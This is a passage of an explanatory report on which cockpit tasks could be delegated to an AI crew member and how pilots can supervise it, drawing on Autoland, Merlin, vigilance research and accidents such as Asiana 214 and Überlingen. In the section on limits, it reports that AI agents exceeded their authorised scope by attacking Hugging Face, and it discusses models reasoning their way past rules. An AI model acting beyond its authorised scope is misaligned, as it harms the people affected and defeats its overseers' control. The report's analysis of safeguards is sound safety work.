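Whether a task can be delegated depends partly on whether the pilot can verify the result in the time available. In the altitude example, the pilot has 2 minutes 40 seconds to notice a wrong setting made at 12,000 feet, but would have only 20 seconds if the aircraft were already at 8,500 feet. A task that is safe to delegate in cruise may therefore be unsafe close to the ground or to another aircraft's altitude.

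Whether a task can be delegated to an AI depends partly on whether the pilot can undo the action. A pilot can turn an altitude knob back, but can't refill a discharged fire extinguisher in flight. A pilot may be able to restart an engine that was shut down by mistake, but the aircraft has less thrust until it restarts.

Whether a crew task can be delegated to an AI depends partly on whether the AI has independent information. To cross-check a value, it needs its own source for the correct one, such as the controller's radio call. To carry out an action, it needs a way to sense the result, or it may report that it has moved a switch that is stuck.

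To take over a task when the AI stops, the pilot has to notice that it has stopped and know how far it got. If it fails halfway through a checklist, the pilot needs to see which items are complete. A pilot who has stopped listening to the radio because the AI was monitoring it can't immediately take over the altitude check.

The pilot can check an AI's action afterwards if it is easy to undo and harmless in the meantime, but someone has to check an irreversible action before the AI takes it. If nobody can specify the right answer in advance, the pilot can verify the AI's choice only by making most of the decision again, so delegating it saves little work.

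In the table, "allow" means the AI may do the task and report it, and "allow with confirmation" means a pilot must approve the action before it takes effect. "Keep human" means a pilot decides and acts, but the AI may supply facts or object.

| Task | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the pilot's readback with the controller's instruction | Allow | The AI can hear the controller for itself, and a false alarm costs only a question |
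| Call out "one thousand to go" | Allow | The rule is simple and a pilot can make a missing call, but the AI must count down to the clearance, not the selected altitude |
| Read a checklist and track its items | Allow | The text is fixed and the pilot hears each item, but an item stays open until a sensor or a pilot confirms it |
| Set a non-critical switch, such as cabin temperature | Allow | A mistake does little harm and the pilot can easily reverse it |
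| Enter a new altitude in the autopilot | Allow with confirmation | The pilot can reverse it, but there may be little time to notice an error |
| Shut down an engine | Keep human | A mistake removes thrust at once, though the AI should check that the pilot has chosen the right engine |
| Choose a diversion airport | Keep human | The choice involves weighing risks that no rule fully covers, though the AI can flag closed airports |
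| Detect incapacitation and raise the alarm | Allow | A false alarm costs little if the first response is a prompt to the pilot |
| Fly a collision-avoidance manoeuvre | Allow | The rule is fixed, the data come from the other aircraft, and there are only seconds to act |
| Start an emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure | Allow | The measurement is clear, the pilots may soon pass out, and an able pilot can cancel the descent |
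| Land with no able pilot | Allow, with a system certified for it | Nobody can confirm or take over, but the alternative is probably a crash |

The verdicts depend on the system's design. Readback checks, for example, would fail the test if the AI had no access to the radio. An LLM also isn't necessarily the right technology for a task marked "allow", since ordinary software can count down to an altitude more reliably.

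Confirmation needs a definite answer from the pilot. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a prototype assistant for airport control towers that can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. In a cockpit, such an assistant would go ahead with those actions if the pilot were unconscious and couldn't veto them.

Pilots' representatives would give AI a smaller role than the one in the table. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper from the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA), argues that AI should only present options, along with its confidence in them. A pilot would choose an option and start any action that followed. The associations worry that if decisions are shared, nobody will know who is responsible, and that pilots may then act to avoid blame instead of aiming for the best outcome.

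Requiring the pilot to approve each of the AI's actions suits engine shutdowns and diversions, but for minor settings it would take up too much of the pilot's attention. If an AI changed 60 settings on a flight and the pilot took five seconds to approve each change, the approvals would take five minutes. The pilot would probably start approving many of them automatically, and might then approve an important action with just as little thought.

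Another objection is that confirmation can itself cause errors. Anna Dietrich, an aviation policy consultant, told The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, that it is generally safer to automate every task within a function, because this leaves fewer chances for miscommunication between people and machines. Engine-control computers work this way, managing fuel flow and power more consistently than a pilot could. This is a good reason to delegate whole tasks instead of fragments, but it's harder to apply to the monitoring pilot's job, much of which is checking and talking to another person.

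### Automatic manoeuvres already in use

Aircraft systems already perform some of the most urgent tasks in the table. These systems follow fixed rules and don't learn from data, so they are evidence of what careful automation can do, but not of what an LLM can do.

The collision-avoidance system on an airliner interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates whether any of them will come too close. If so, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend, and coordinates with the other aircraft's system so that the two don't choose the same direction. On some Airbus models, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre, and the pilots can disconnect it. Asking the pilots to confirm the manoeuvre first would use up much of the time available. The collision-avoidance system's information doesn't depend on what the pilots or the controller believe, but it does depend on the other aircraft's transponder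 reporting the right altitude.

An automatic emergency descent starts from an even simpler signal, abnormally low cabin pressure. Garmin, an American avionics manufacturer, sells a system that does this, called Emergency Descent Mode. At high altitude, the pilots may soon be unable to act, so waiting for their approval would be dangerous. A needless descent is also risky because other aircraft or mountains may be below, but a healthy crew can stop it.

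### Garmin Autoland

Garmin's Autoland goes much further and lands the aircraft. The Air Current traces the idea to a 1999 accident in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and its pilots stopped responding. The jet flew on for nearly four hours before crashing in South Dakota, killing all six people on board, including the golfer Payne Stewart.

Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button. According to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026), it can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding to repeated prompts. A prolonged emergency descent can trigger it too.

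Autoland first keeps the wings level and holds the speed, or climbs if there is high ground nearby, while it chooses an airport, taking account of the runway's dimensions, the terrain, the wind and any rain or snow. It then flies an approach using satellite navigation, raises the nose just before touchdown, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. Meanwhile, it sends an emergency code to air traffic control, broadcasts spoken messages and shows the passengers instructions on the cockpit screens.

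Airliners could land themselves in thick fog long before Garmin's Autoland, but those systems require two or three sets of important equipment and an airport with suitable navigation aids. Garmin wanted a system that owners of smaller aircraft could afford and that worked at smaller airports. Phil Straub, the head of its aviation division, told The Air Current that the usual standard for airliners, no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours, would have put the system out of reach.

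Garmin argued that regulators should judge an emergency system differently, because a flight that has lost its crew has little chance of ending well. The FAA and EASA generally agreed and relaxed some requirements, though Straub wouldn't specify which. Garmin still had to analyse how the system could fail and test it extensively in flight. Flight tests began in 2014, the system made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016, and the FAA certified it in 2020.

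More than 2,500 aircraft now have Garmin Autoland, but only one activation in a real emergency is on record (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). These are private and business aircraft, including small jets, but not airliners. In September 2026, the FAA and EASA approved Autoland for another single-engine turboprop, the PC-12 PRO (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*).

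### The emergency of December 2025

The one Autoland activation happened on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop with two pilots and no passengers, had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

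Neither pilot was incapacitated. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying that the pilots chose to leave the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains, didn't know why the cabin had lost pressure, and had a system that was "binary (all-or-nothing)". They monitored it and were prepared to take over. This is the company's account, and the pilots hadn't spoken publicly when The Air Current reported on the event.

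Autoland broadcast "pilot incapacitation" anyway. Thurber reports in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* that the tower controller treated the aircraft as having no working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and closed the airport to other traffic. Another pilot in the area heard one of the King Air's pilots on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask. According to a recording reported by The Air Current, the crew could use only that frequency, and someone else said on the radio that the crew would have to cancel Autoland to change it.

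These limits made sense for the emergency Garmin had in mind, in which there is no able pilot on board and a frightened passenger might do harm by changing settings. Garmin therefore designed the screens to keep passengers away from the controls. It gave less thought to what a conscious pilot might want to do.

Autoland also can't break off a landing and try again. A pilot supervising it would need to know this in case an aircraft or vehicle moved onto the runway, but the King Air's flight manual supplement doesn't mention this limitation. The supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Buffalo River cited the captain's legal authority to depart from any rule as far as an emergency requires.

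The landing shows that the equipment can work in a real emergency, but a single success is weak evidence of how often it would fail. Most of the evidence for its reliability still comes from Garmin's tests. The FAA began an investigation, according to FlightGlobal, and Garmin said it was learning from the event.

The King Air's pilots used Autoland, an emergency system, as a kind of second crew. That may have been sensible in their situation, but regulators had certified Autoland to work when nobody could supervise it. An AI crew member would normally work beside an able pilot and would need to let that pilot use the radio, change the destination and take back some tasks without switching everything off.

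### Why an emergency landing is easier to justify

Autoland takes full control and lands the aircraft with nobody able to check it. It is still easier to justify than many smaller forms of delegation, because when no pilot is able to fly, the alternative is much worse.

An automatic landing system that would be excellent in an emergency could be intolerable for routine use. Suppose it fails once in every 100 attempts, a figure chosen only for illustration. If 100 aircraft lost their only pilot and nobody else on board could fly, the system would save 99 of them. If airlines used it for a million ordinary landings, 10,000 would fail.

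The American accident data from the 1980s, described earlier, show that the benefit of an automatic landing system depends on whether another pilot can take over. Such a system might have saved many of the people who died on charter and other on-demand flights after the only pilot became incapacitated. On scheduled airlines, there were no deaths from pilot incapacitation to prevent, because the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time.

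An airline couldn't use Autoland's safety case to justify removing the second pilot, because Garmin compared the system with an aircraft that nobody on board could fly. An airline that chose to fly without a second pilot should instead compare the system with the first officer who could have been there. A system for everyday use also has to meet a stricter standard. Reliable Robotics, which is developing an autopilot for every phase of flight, told The Air Current that it is designing to the normal safety requirements for small aircraft and to the existing standards for automatic landing.

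The argument also depends on the system activating only in a real emergency. The incapacitation detector in the earlier example would raise about 900 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm started a landing that the pilots couldn't cancel, and one landing in 100 failed, the system would cause about nine crashes for every flight it saved. The system must therefore prompt the pilot first and let an able pilot cancel the landing.

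### Merlin Pilot

Merlin, a company in Boston, is trying to automate ordinary flying. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a test flight in a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, on which the test pilot kept his hands off the controls. An AI speech model interpreted instructions from a mock air traffic controller and replied over the radio in a synthetic voice. The pilot said "Authorize", and the aircraft began turning to its new course. It later landed itself in a slight crosswind.

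Having the AI propose a heading and the pilot say "Authorize" before the aircraft turns is an example of delegation with confirmation. A pilot who has heard the controller's instruction can check the proposal against it, and saying one word takes hardly any time. But a pilot can say "Authorize" without knowing the right heading, whereas stating the number would show that they know it.

The flight was a demonstration in an experimental aircraft, and a mock controller may be easier to understand than a real one on a crowded frequency. Merlin (2026) announced in July that its Caravan had also landed autonomously at the Oshkosh air show in Wisconsin, and the company reports hundreds of test flights. Those flights show that the system can fly and land an aircraft, but judging it as a crew member also requires data on how often it misunderstood a clearance and how often the pilot caught the mistake.

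Merlin is also working towards certification. *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that New Zealand's regulator has completed a review of how the company verified its software for flight control and automated communication. Such a review, which comes before certification, confirms that Merlin tested the software against its written requirements, but those requirements may still omit something that matters in flight.

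Merlin says it has also agreed with the regulator on the evidence needed to show that its AI for interpreting speech is safe, though this doesn't mean it has that evidence yet. The agreement could be important for other developers, because many of the second pilot's checks require listening to the radio.

Merlin's plans for large cargo aircraft are closer to an AI second pilot. In May 2026, Merlin said that its system would work alongside the crew, managing aircraft systems, monitoring the environment and handling communications. Those tasks make up much of the monitoring pilot's job, but the product is still only planned. Judged by the five questions, some of the tasks would be easier to delegate than others. Tuning a radio is easy to reverse, for example, whereas accepting a clearance commits the aircraft to an instruction that the pilot may not have heard.

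### Help with decisions

Other developers leave the flying to the pilots and try to help them decide. The Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial is developing FOR-DEC AI, named after a method that airline crews use. The letters stand for facts, options, risks, decision, execution and check. The software would organise the information, compare the options and point out what is uncertain, and the company says the pilot would still make the decisions.

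In September 2026, EASA chose Kairos Aeroespacial's FOR-DEC system as one of ten finalists from 50 entries in a competition for AI in aviation, Ryan reports. Conference attendees voted on the winners, so a place in the final isn't a safety approval. *FOR-DEC Operational Decision-Support System*, the company's brochure for investors, claims that the company validated the system in an A350 simulator but gives no results, so readers can't use it to judge whether crews made better decisions with the system.

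The six steps are a useful way to divide up a diversion decision. An AI could gather many of the facts, such as which airports are closed, and the pilot could check them against the original notices. It could also list the options, but that gives it more influence than it might seem to, because a busy pilot may never consider the best airport if the list omits it. If the software calculated landing distances without the thrust reversers, as three of the A350 crews did, its list would leave out every nearby runway, and choosing from that list wouldn't correct the error.

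Weighing the risks is harder still to delegate. A European prototype described in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* suggests diversion airports based on factors such as the runway, the fuel and the passengers' onward connections. No measurement can determine how much extra risk a better connection is worth, so the developers or the airline have to decide that for the software, and the crew may disagree with them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) places the prototype at EASA's Level 2B because the crew would negotiate with it, although they would stay in charge.

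Lufthansa Group has investigated an LLM-based troubleshooting assistant. EASA (2025) reports that the group discussed the work at a conference in August 2025, but gives no results and doesn't specify who would use the assistant. The user matters because the same answer could be safe for a maintenance engineer on the ground, who may have an hour to compare it with a manual and can order another inspection, but unsafe for a pilot with a fire warning, who may have only a minute.

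Some claims about cockpit assistants go beyond the published evidence. DLR's *DARWIN* claims that flight trials of its digital co-pilot confirm that it can "safely support" extended minimum crew operations (eMCO) and single-pilot operations. Trials can show that an assistant works in the situations the researchers chose, but showing that a flight with one pilot is as safe as one with two would also require evidence about rare failures. Zon and Roelen concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet demonstrate equal safety for eMCO.

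### Limits the model can't change

Deciding which tasks to delegate is useful only if the AI keeps to them. OpenAI reported in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its general-purpose AI agents likely attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, exceeding their authorised scope.

A developer could write the limits into the model's instructions, such as "never shut down an engine", but the model would have to interpret the rule correctly and follow it every time. The same faulty reasoning that leads a model to the wrong action could also lead it to decide that the rule doesn't apply, much as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning led it to skip the first step in the electrical fire.

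A safer design puts ordinary software between the model and the aircraft. The model can request any action, but the software passes on only those on a fixed list, such as changing the cabin temperature. For a new altitude, the software also waits for the pilot to press a button that the model can't operate. The software has no connection to the engine shutdown controls, so the model can't shut down an engine even if it misunderstands the situation or wrongly concludes that it should. Engineers can test such a list far more thoroughly than everything an LLM might do.

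The limits would also have to cover combinations of actions, because settings that are harmless alone can be dangerous together or in the wrong order. The software should restrict how often the model can act, so that it can't keep reversing a pilot's correction, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX.

Even a well-designed filter can only block actions that the AI requests directly. If the AI convinces the pilot that the left engine is on fire when the fire is in the right engine, the pilot may shut down the left engine by hand.

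## How can a pilot supervise an AI crew member?

Software limits can stop an AI from shutting down an engine, but the pilot has to catch errors those limits can't detect, such as a misheard clearance. The pilot gets less practice at catching these errors as the AI makes fewer of them.

Suppose a pilot makes 500 flights a year, and an AI sets the altitude for 20 clearances on each. An AI that gets 1 setting in 100 wrong makes 100 errors a year, or one every five flights, while one that gets 1 in 10,000 wrong makes one a year. A pilot who catches 90% of the errors in the first case might catch only half in the second, after thousands of correct settings.

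The better AI is still far safer, because only one of its errors gets past the pilot every two years, compared with ten a year for the first AI. But a manufacturer that assumed the pilot would still catch 90% of errors would expect only one every ten years, a fifth of the actual rate. The pilot's declining attention is therefore not a good reason to choose a worse AI, but safety calculations should account for it instead of assuming that the pilot is an equally good backup however rarely the AI fails.

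### Watching for rare errors

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. It usually declines in laboratory experiments, often within 15 minutes. Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, tested whether the same happens in a cockpit. They had 16 airline pilots act as pilot monitoring in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, on three flight segments averaging 16.5 minutes, and counted the pilots' altitude callouts. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about.

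The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), close to the third that Berman saw crews miss on real flights. They did no worse at the end of a segment than at the start. Other work often interrupted their monitoring, so they seldom stared at the instruments for long, but the interruptions also caused some misses. Pilots who were talking or operating equipment when a callout was due made it 42% of the time, compared with 82% for pilots who were only monitoring.

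This seems to favour giving the radio and the checklists to an AI so that the pilot can concentrate on monitoring, but the pilots' minds wandered more when they had nothing else to do. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight in 10% of the checks made while they were busy and 43% of those made while they weren't. With the automation fully in use, they reported such thoughts 21% of the time as pilot flying and 41% as pilot monitoring, although they had similar free time in both roles. An AI that took over most of the work could leave its supervisor in the situation where the pilots' minds wandered most.

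Pilots had some control over when their minds wandered. On the approach, they did most of their daydreaming in the breaks between altitude assignments and missed few callouts because of it. On the arrival, the altitude assignments came almost without pause, and daydreaming was associated with more missed callouts. A pilot supervising an AI that could fail at any moment would have no safe time to daydream. The segments were too short to show what happens over hours of cruise.

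A human colleague also helps a pilot stay alert by talking. In Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Sami Makaleinen argues that conversation reduces boredom and keeps both pilots involved in the flight. An AI that spoke only when something was wrong would not help the pilot in this way on a routine night flight.

### Complacency

In this research, complacency means checking an automated system too little because it seems to be working. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple computer simulation in four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's detection rate stayed high or stayed low throughout for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes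 for the others.

After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing what the routine had missed. The effect disappeared when watching the systems was their only task. People therefore seem to neglect an automated monitor when other work competes for their attention, as it normally does for a pilot working with an AI crew member.

The result also suggests that automation doesn't have to be very good to make people complacent, because a constant low detection rate had the same effect. People may stop checking a system simply because it behaves consistently. Making an AI crew member deliberately erratic would presumably keep its pilot alert, but regulators would not certify such a system.

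Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments and found complacency when people had several tasks at once. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove it. An airline therefore can't solve the problem by choosing experienced captains or telling them to be careful.

People are not necessarily bad at every kind of monitoring. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues point out in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the report most often cited for the view that people monitor poorly called them poor *passive* monitors. How much a pilot misses depends partly on the tasks designers leave for the pilot, and designers can change those tasks.

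### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for themselves. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared the two cases in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. Participants ran a simulated industrial process with a decision aid that was right on every trial until they had come to depend on it. Then, without warning, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis and another group none. Both groups did worse than before, but accuracy fell much less in the group that got no diagnosis, whose members at least knew that they had to work out the answer themselves.

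In the altitude example, an AI that wrongly announces "eight thousand confirmed" is therefore likely to do more harm than one that announces it couldn't hear the clearance. Saying nothing at all is more dangerous than the experiment suggests. The participants could see that their advice was missing, but a monitor is normally silent, so a pilot may not notice that it missed a check.

Recent simulator work shows some signs of the same problem, such as the two crashes that Arnold and colleagues attributed to an LLM assistant. But most of the recent tests used only a couple of scenarios, which can't show how pilots treat an assistant that has been right for six months. A better trial would follow Wickens and colleagues by having pilots work with the assistant over many sessions before introducing a single plausible error.

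### Losing the skill to take over

A pilot who notices that the AI is wrong still has to be able to do the task. The 16 pilots who missed a quarter of their callouts also flew separate tests in the same simulator, with and without automation. All had trained thoroughly in flying by hand and navigating by radio beacons. Only two still practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and its steering guidance switched off, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

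The pilots had kept their skill at handling the controls fairly well. Flying by hand on arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer. Seven pilots misjudged the point where they should break off the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one made no significant error.

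The researchers also made one altimeter lag, after secretly disabling the alert that would normally report the fault. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared the reading with another altimeter, and 12 strayed from their altitude. Cross-checking is the skill a supervisor of an AI needs most, yet five of these experienced captains and first officers didn't do it even after noticing a problem.

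Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was on tended to make more navigation errors without it, with a correlation of 0.56. This fits the idea that pilots keep their navigation skills by following what the automation does, but doesn't prove it, because nobody had tested the same pilots earlier in their careers and less able pilots may daydream more.

### Asiana Flight 214

Supervision can also fail because the crew misunderstands what the automation is doing. On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 was too high on a visual approach to San Francisco. An experienced captain who was new to the 777 was flying, his instructor was monitoring, and a third pilot was watching from a seat behind them.

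The pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend, but the crew had already set the altitude to 3,000 feet for a possible go-around, so the aircraft began to climb towards it. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it left the levers where they were and stopped controlling the speed. The display showed the change of mode, but none of the three pilots noticed. The pilot flying believed the automatic throttle would keep the aircraft from getting too slow.

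The aircraft's target speed was 137 knots, but it slowed to about 103 before striking the sea wall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The crew recognised the danger only in the last seconds, too late to climb away. Casner and Schooler cite the accident as evidence that adding pilots doesn't guarantee good monitoring, since the falling speed was in plain view.

The automatic throttle worked as Boeing had designed it to. The NTSB criticised the crew's monitoring, but it also found that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not explained the system's complexities well enough. It also found that the airline encouraged pilots to use automation fully and did little to encourage them to fly by hand. More vigilance alone might not have saved the flight, because a pilot who believes a machine is controlling the speed has less reason to check the speed.

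An LLM would probably be harder to understand than the 777's autothrottle, which has a fixed set of modes that a pilot can learn. The crew would need to know at all times which duties the AI is performing and, above all, which it has stopped performing.

### Three forms of supervision

A pilot can approve each of the AI's actions, approve a plan and let the AI carry it out, or leave the AI alone and intervene only when something goes wrong.

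| Form | What the pilot must know | Time it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The right value for this action, from a source other than the AI | A few seconds each time, before the action takes effect | The pilot approves out of habit, or is too busy to answer |
| Approving a plan | The goal, the assumptions behind the plan, and what would make it invalid | A minute or more in advance, and again after each change | Circumstances change and the AI continues with the old plan |
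| Intervening on exceptions | What the AI is doing now, where its limits are, and how to take over | Almost none in normal flight, then perhaps only a few seconds | The AI doesn't recognise the exception, or the pilot can't catch up in time |

Many pilots would choose to approve each of the AI's actions. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots, for *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*. One wanted to be involved "before my aircraft does anything automatically". Four interviews can't show what pilots in general think, but the pilots' associations ask for much the same. The weakness of this approach is that approval can become a habit, so for a new altitude or heading the pilot should state the number instead of just saying "Authorize", as Merlin's test pilot did.

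When approving a plan, the pilot considers several actions together. Before the descent, the AI might propose to leave cruise at a certain point, cross a beacon at 10,000 feet, level off at 8,000, and slow down for a particular runway. The pilot then has time to judge whether the plan makes sense as a whole, which is hard to do from a series of separate requests. But a single wrong number is easier to miss in a plan that otherwise makes sense.

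The approval should also expire when circumstances change. If the controller changes the runway, for example, the approved descent no longer leads where the aircraft is going. The AI should then announce that the plan no longer applies, list what has changed, and ask for approval again. One of the test pilots whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed expected trouble with such changes, because the help that engineers prepare for one mission may not fit once the mission changes. Arrivals change often, so the AI could end up asking for repeated approvals just when the pilot is busiest.

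A pilot can supervise the AI by intervening only on exceptions, which takes the least work most of the time but can suddenly demand a great deal. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* calls this "management by exception" and associates it with EASA's Level 3A. To intervene, according to Neogi and colleagues, a pilot needs enough awareness of the situation, enough time, and the skill to act. A pilot who has left the AI alone for an hour may lack any of these. For example, a pilot who learns of a wrong altitude setting only 500 feet above the cleared level has about 20 seconds to correct it, and could spend all of them recovering from the surprise.

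The supervisor may also be busy when the exception occurs. Neogi and colleagues describe a computer model of a drone delivery service in which five vehicles, one with a failing battery, make 60 flights in a day. None of the monitoring arrangements they tried detected the failing battery perfectly. When the agents had too much to do, they put off monitoring until it was too late to help. The model contained no real people, but the same thing probably happens in a cockpit, because everyone can see the consequences of delaying a task, while skipping a check usually has none.

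A sensible design would use all three forms on the same flight. The pilot would approve the descent as a plan, confirm each new altitude by stating it, and leave the routine callouts to the AI. The number of approvals required should depend partly on what keeps the pilot informed, because a pilot who states twenty altitudes per flight also practices listening to the controller.

### Settling a disagreement about altitude

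A pilot and an AI that check each other will sometimes disagree, and the airline has to decide beforehand what happens when they do. The following proposed protocol covers the altitude example, in which the pilot has set 6,000 feet instead of 8,000 and the AI has heard the clearance on the radio. It builds on the FAA's advice on unanswered challenges. The times assume a descent from 12,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute.

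| Time after the setting | Height | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 11,750 feet | The AI states the difference and its source: "Six thousand set. I heard the controller say eight thousand." |
| By 20 seconds | 11,500 feet | The pilot answers with a number and a source, or asks the controller |
| 20 seconds, if there is no answer | 11,500 feet | The AI repeats the challenge, louder, and adds "Answer required" |
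| 30 seconds, if there is still no answer | 11,250 feet | The AI treats the pilot as possibly incapacitated, sounds an alert, and calls the other pilot if there is one |
| 120 seconds, if nobody has answered | 9,000 feet | Ordinary software sets the aircraft to level off at 8,000, and announces it |

The AI gives its source because "check altitude" alone would leave the pilot guessing what prompted it. The pilots Zhang and colleagues interviewed particularly wanted reasons when a system disagreed with them. When there is time, the AI could avoid biasing the pilot by first asking for the cleared altitude.

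The pilot's answer must give a number and its source, as in "Six thousand, the controller amended it". "Checked" isn't enough, for the same reason that it's a poor reply to a checklist item. If the pilot can't name a source, the crew asks the controller to repeat the clearance. The controller will usually settle it within seconds, so the crew should seldom have to decide who prevails.

When the pilot and the AI disagree, a pilot who is awake and has given a source should prevail. The captain's authority is one reason, and the risk of false alarms is another. In the earlier example of a monitor that mishears 1% of clearances, fewer than a third of its altitude alarms were real. If such an AI overruled the pilot every time, most of its corrections would replace a right altitude with a wrong one. The AI should state its disagreement once more, record it, then stop, because an argument would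 distract the pilot from flying. It should speak up again if it gets new evidence, such as high ground on the terrain map.

The last row applies only when nobody answers. In a descent, levelling off at the higher of the two altitudes is normally safer. An aircraft that descends to 6,000 feet when it was cleared only to 8,000 may hit a mountain, whereas one that stops at 8,000 when it was cleared to 6,000 may get in the way of other traffic, but the controller can see it and call. In a climb, the lower altitude would often be the better default, unless there is high ground ahead. The pilot should be able to cancel the change with one button, and the software should make it only once, unlike MCAS on the 737 MAX, which could activate repeatedly.

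### Überlingen: when there is no time to ask

The protocol would have failed in the collision over Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A passenger Tupolev Tu-154 and a cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone, noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems, which had coordinated with each other, instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

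The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the system's instruction to climb. Another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend. The controller, who didn't know about the system's instructions, repeated his instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew also descended, as their system had instructed. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the systems gave their first instructions, killing all 71 people on board the two planes.

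Someone in the Tupolev's cockpit had pointed out that the controller and the collision-avoidance system disagreed, as a good monitor should, but the crew had no clear rule about which to follow. Their manual described the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and the system as an additional aid, and the international guidance of the time was incomplete and partly contradictory. Asking the controller settles most disagreements about altitude, but here it would have made matters worse because his instruction was the mistake.

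In this task, the collision-avoidance system deserved priority over the controller. It got its information directly from the other aircraft, while the controller was handling other traffic and relying on a radar picture that refreshed only every few seconds. It had also coordinated its manoeuvre with the other aircraft's system, which no crew could have done in the time left. Pilots must now follow the system even when the controller contradicts it. This rule works only if both crews obey it, because a crew that climbs or descends on its own judgement can cancel out the other's correct manoeuvre.

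An AI crew member on such a flight should support the instruction that has priority ("Climb, follow the collision warning") rather than offer a third opinion. It should also tell the controller that the aircraft is responding to the warning, and challenge the pilot at once if the aircraft goes the other way. An airline therefore needs a short list of hazards that specifies which source to follow for each, and the altitude protocol for everything else. Pilots would have to learn the list well enough to follow it without discussion when a warning sounds.

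### The F-16: taking control for a few seconds

In some emergencies, even a spoken instruction is useless. US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted by the last moment when recovery is possible, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and returns control to the pilot.

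In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out in a hard turn and his F-16 dived towards the ground. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him to recover, but he couldn't respond. The jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out of the dive. An AI crew member that could only repeat and escalate a challenge would have helped no more than the instructor's calls did.

Pilots are usually wary of machines that overrule them. A test pilot interviewed by Zhang and colleagues had objected to a system that would have kept his aircraft out of a forbidden area. He said the system should warn him but never stop him, because his mission might lie inside the area. The ground-collision system avoids this objection because no pilot intends to fly into a hillside, so it doesn't depend on predicting what the pilot wants. Its engineers ranked avoiding the ground third among their requirements,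 after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. It intervenes as late as it can, so a skilled pilot flying low on purpose rarely notices it.

On an airliner, the system would have to act earlier. An airliner's structure is designed for about 2.5 g, and an aircraft that pulls up at 2 g needs roughly four times as much height to level out from a given dive and speed as one that pulls up at 5 g. Because it would be less certain at that point that the pilot won't pull up, the system would interrupt more approaches that would have ended safely. It would also have to let the aircraft land.

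Judging by the F-16's system, a machine may override a pilot who doesn't respond when the danger is certain and seconds away, the right response hardly depends on the pilot's plans, and the pilot gets control back at once. A wrong altitude two minutes from the cleared level meets none of these conditions, which is why the altitude protocol waits so long. An AI's opinion about a diversion doesn't meet them either.

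### What the AI should announce

The crew of Asiana 214 needed to hear that nothing was controlling the speed. An AI crew member should announce when it stops doing a job, for example "I've lost the radio, I'm not checking clearances". It should also announce any change it makes to the aircraft, any departure from a checklist, and any difference between what it expects and what it observes. Routine confirmations can go on a screen for the pilot to read when convenient.

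Too many announcements would be as bad as too few. One pilot in the interviews complained of a system that responds to everything the pilot does by asking what he is doing. Another said he checks the hydraulic pressure, normally about 270 bar, by looking at whether the needle is in the green range rather than interpreting the number. An AI could similarly show that its checks are normal and speak only about any that aren't.

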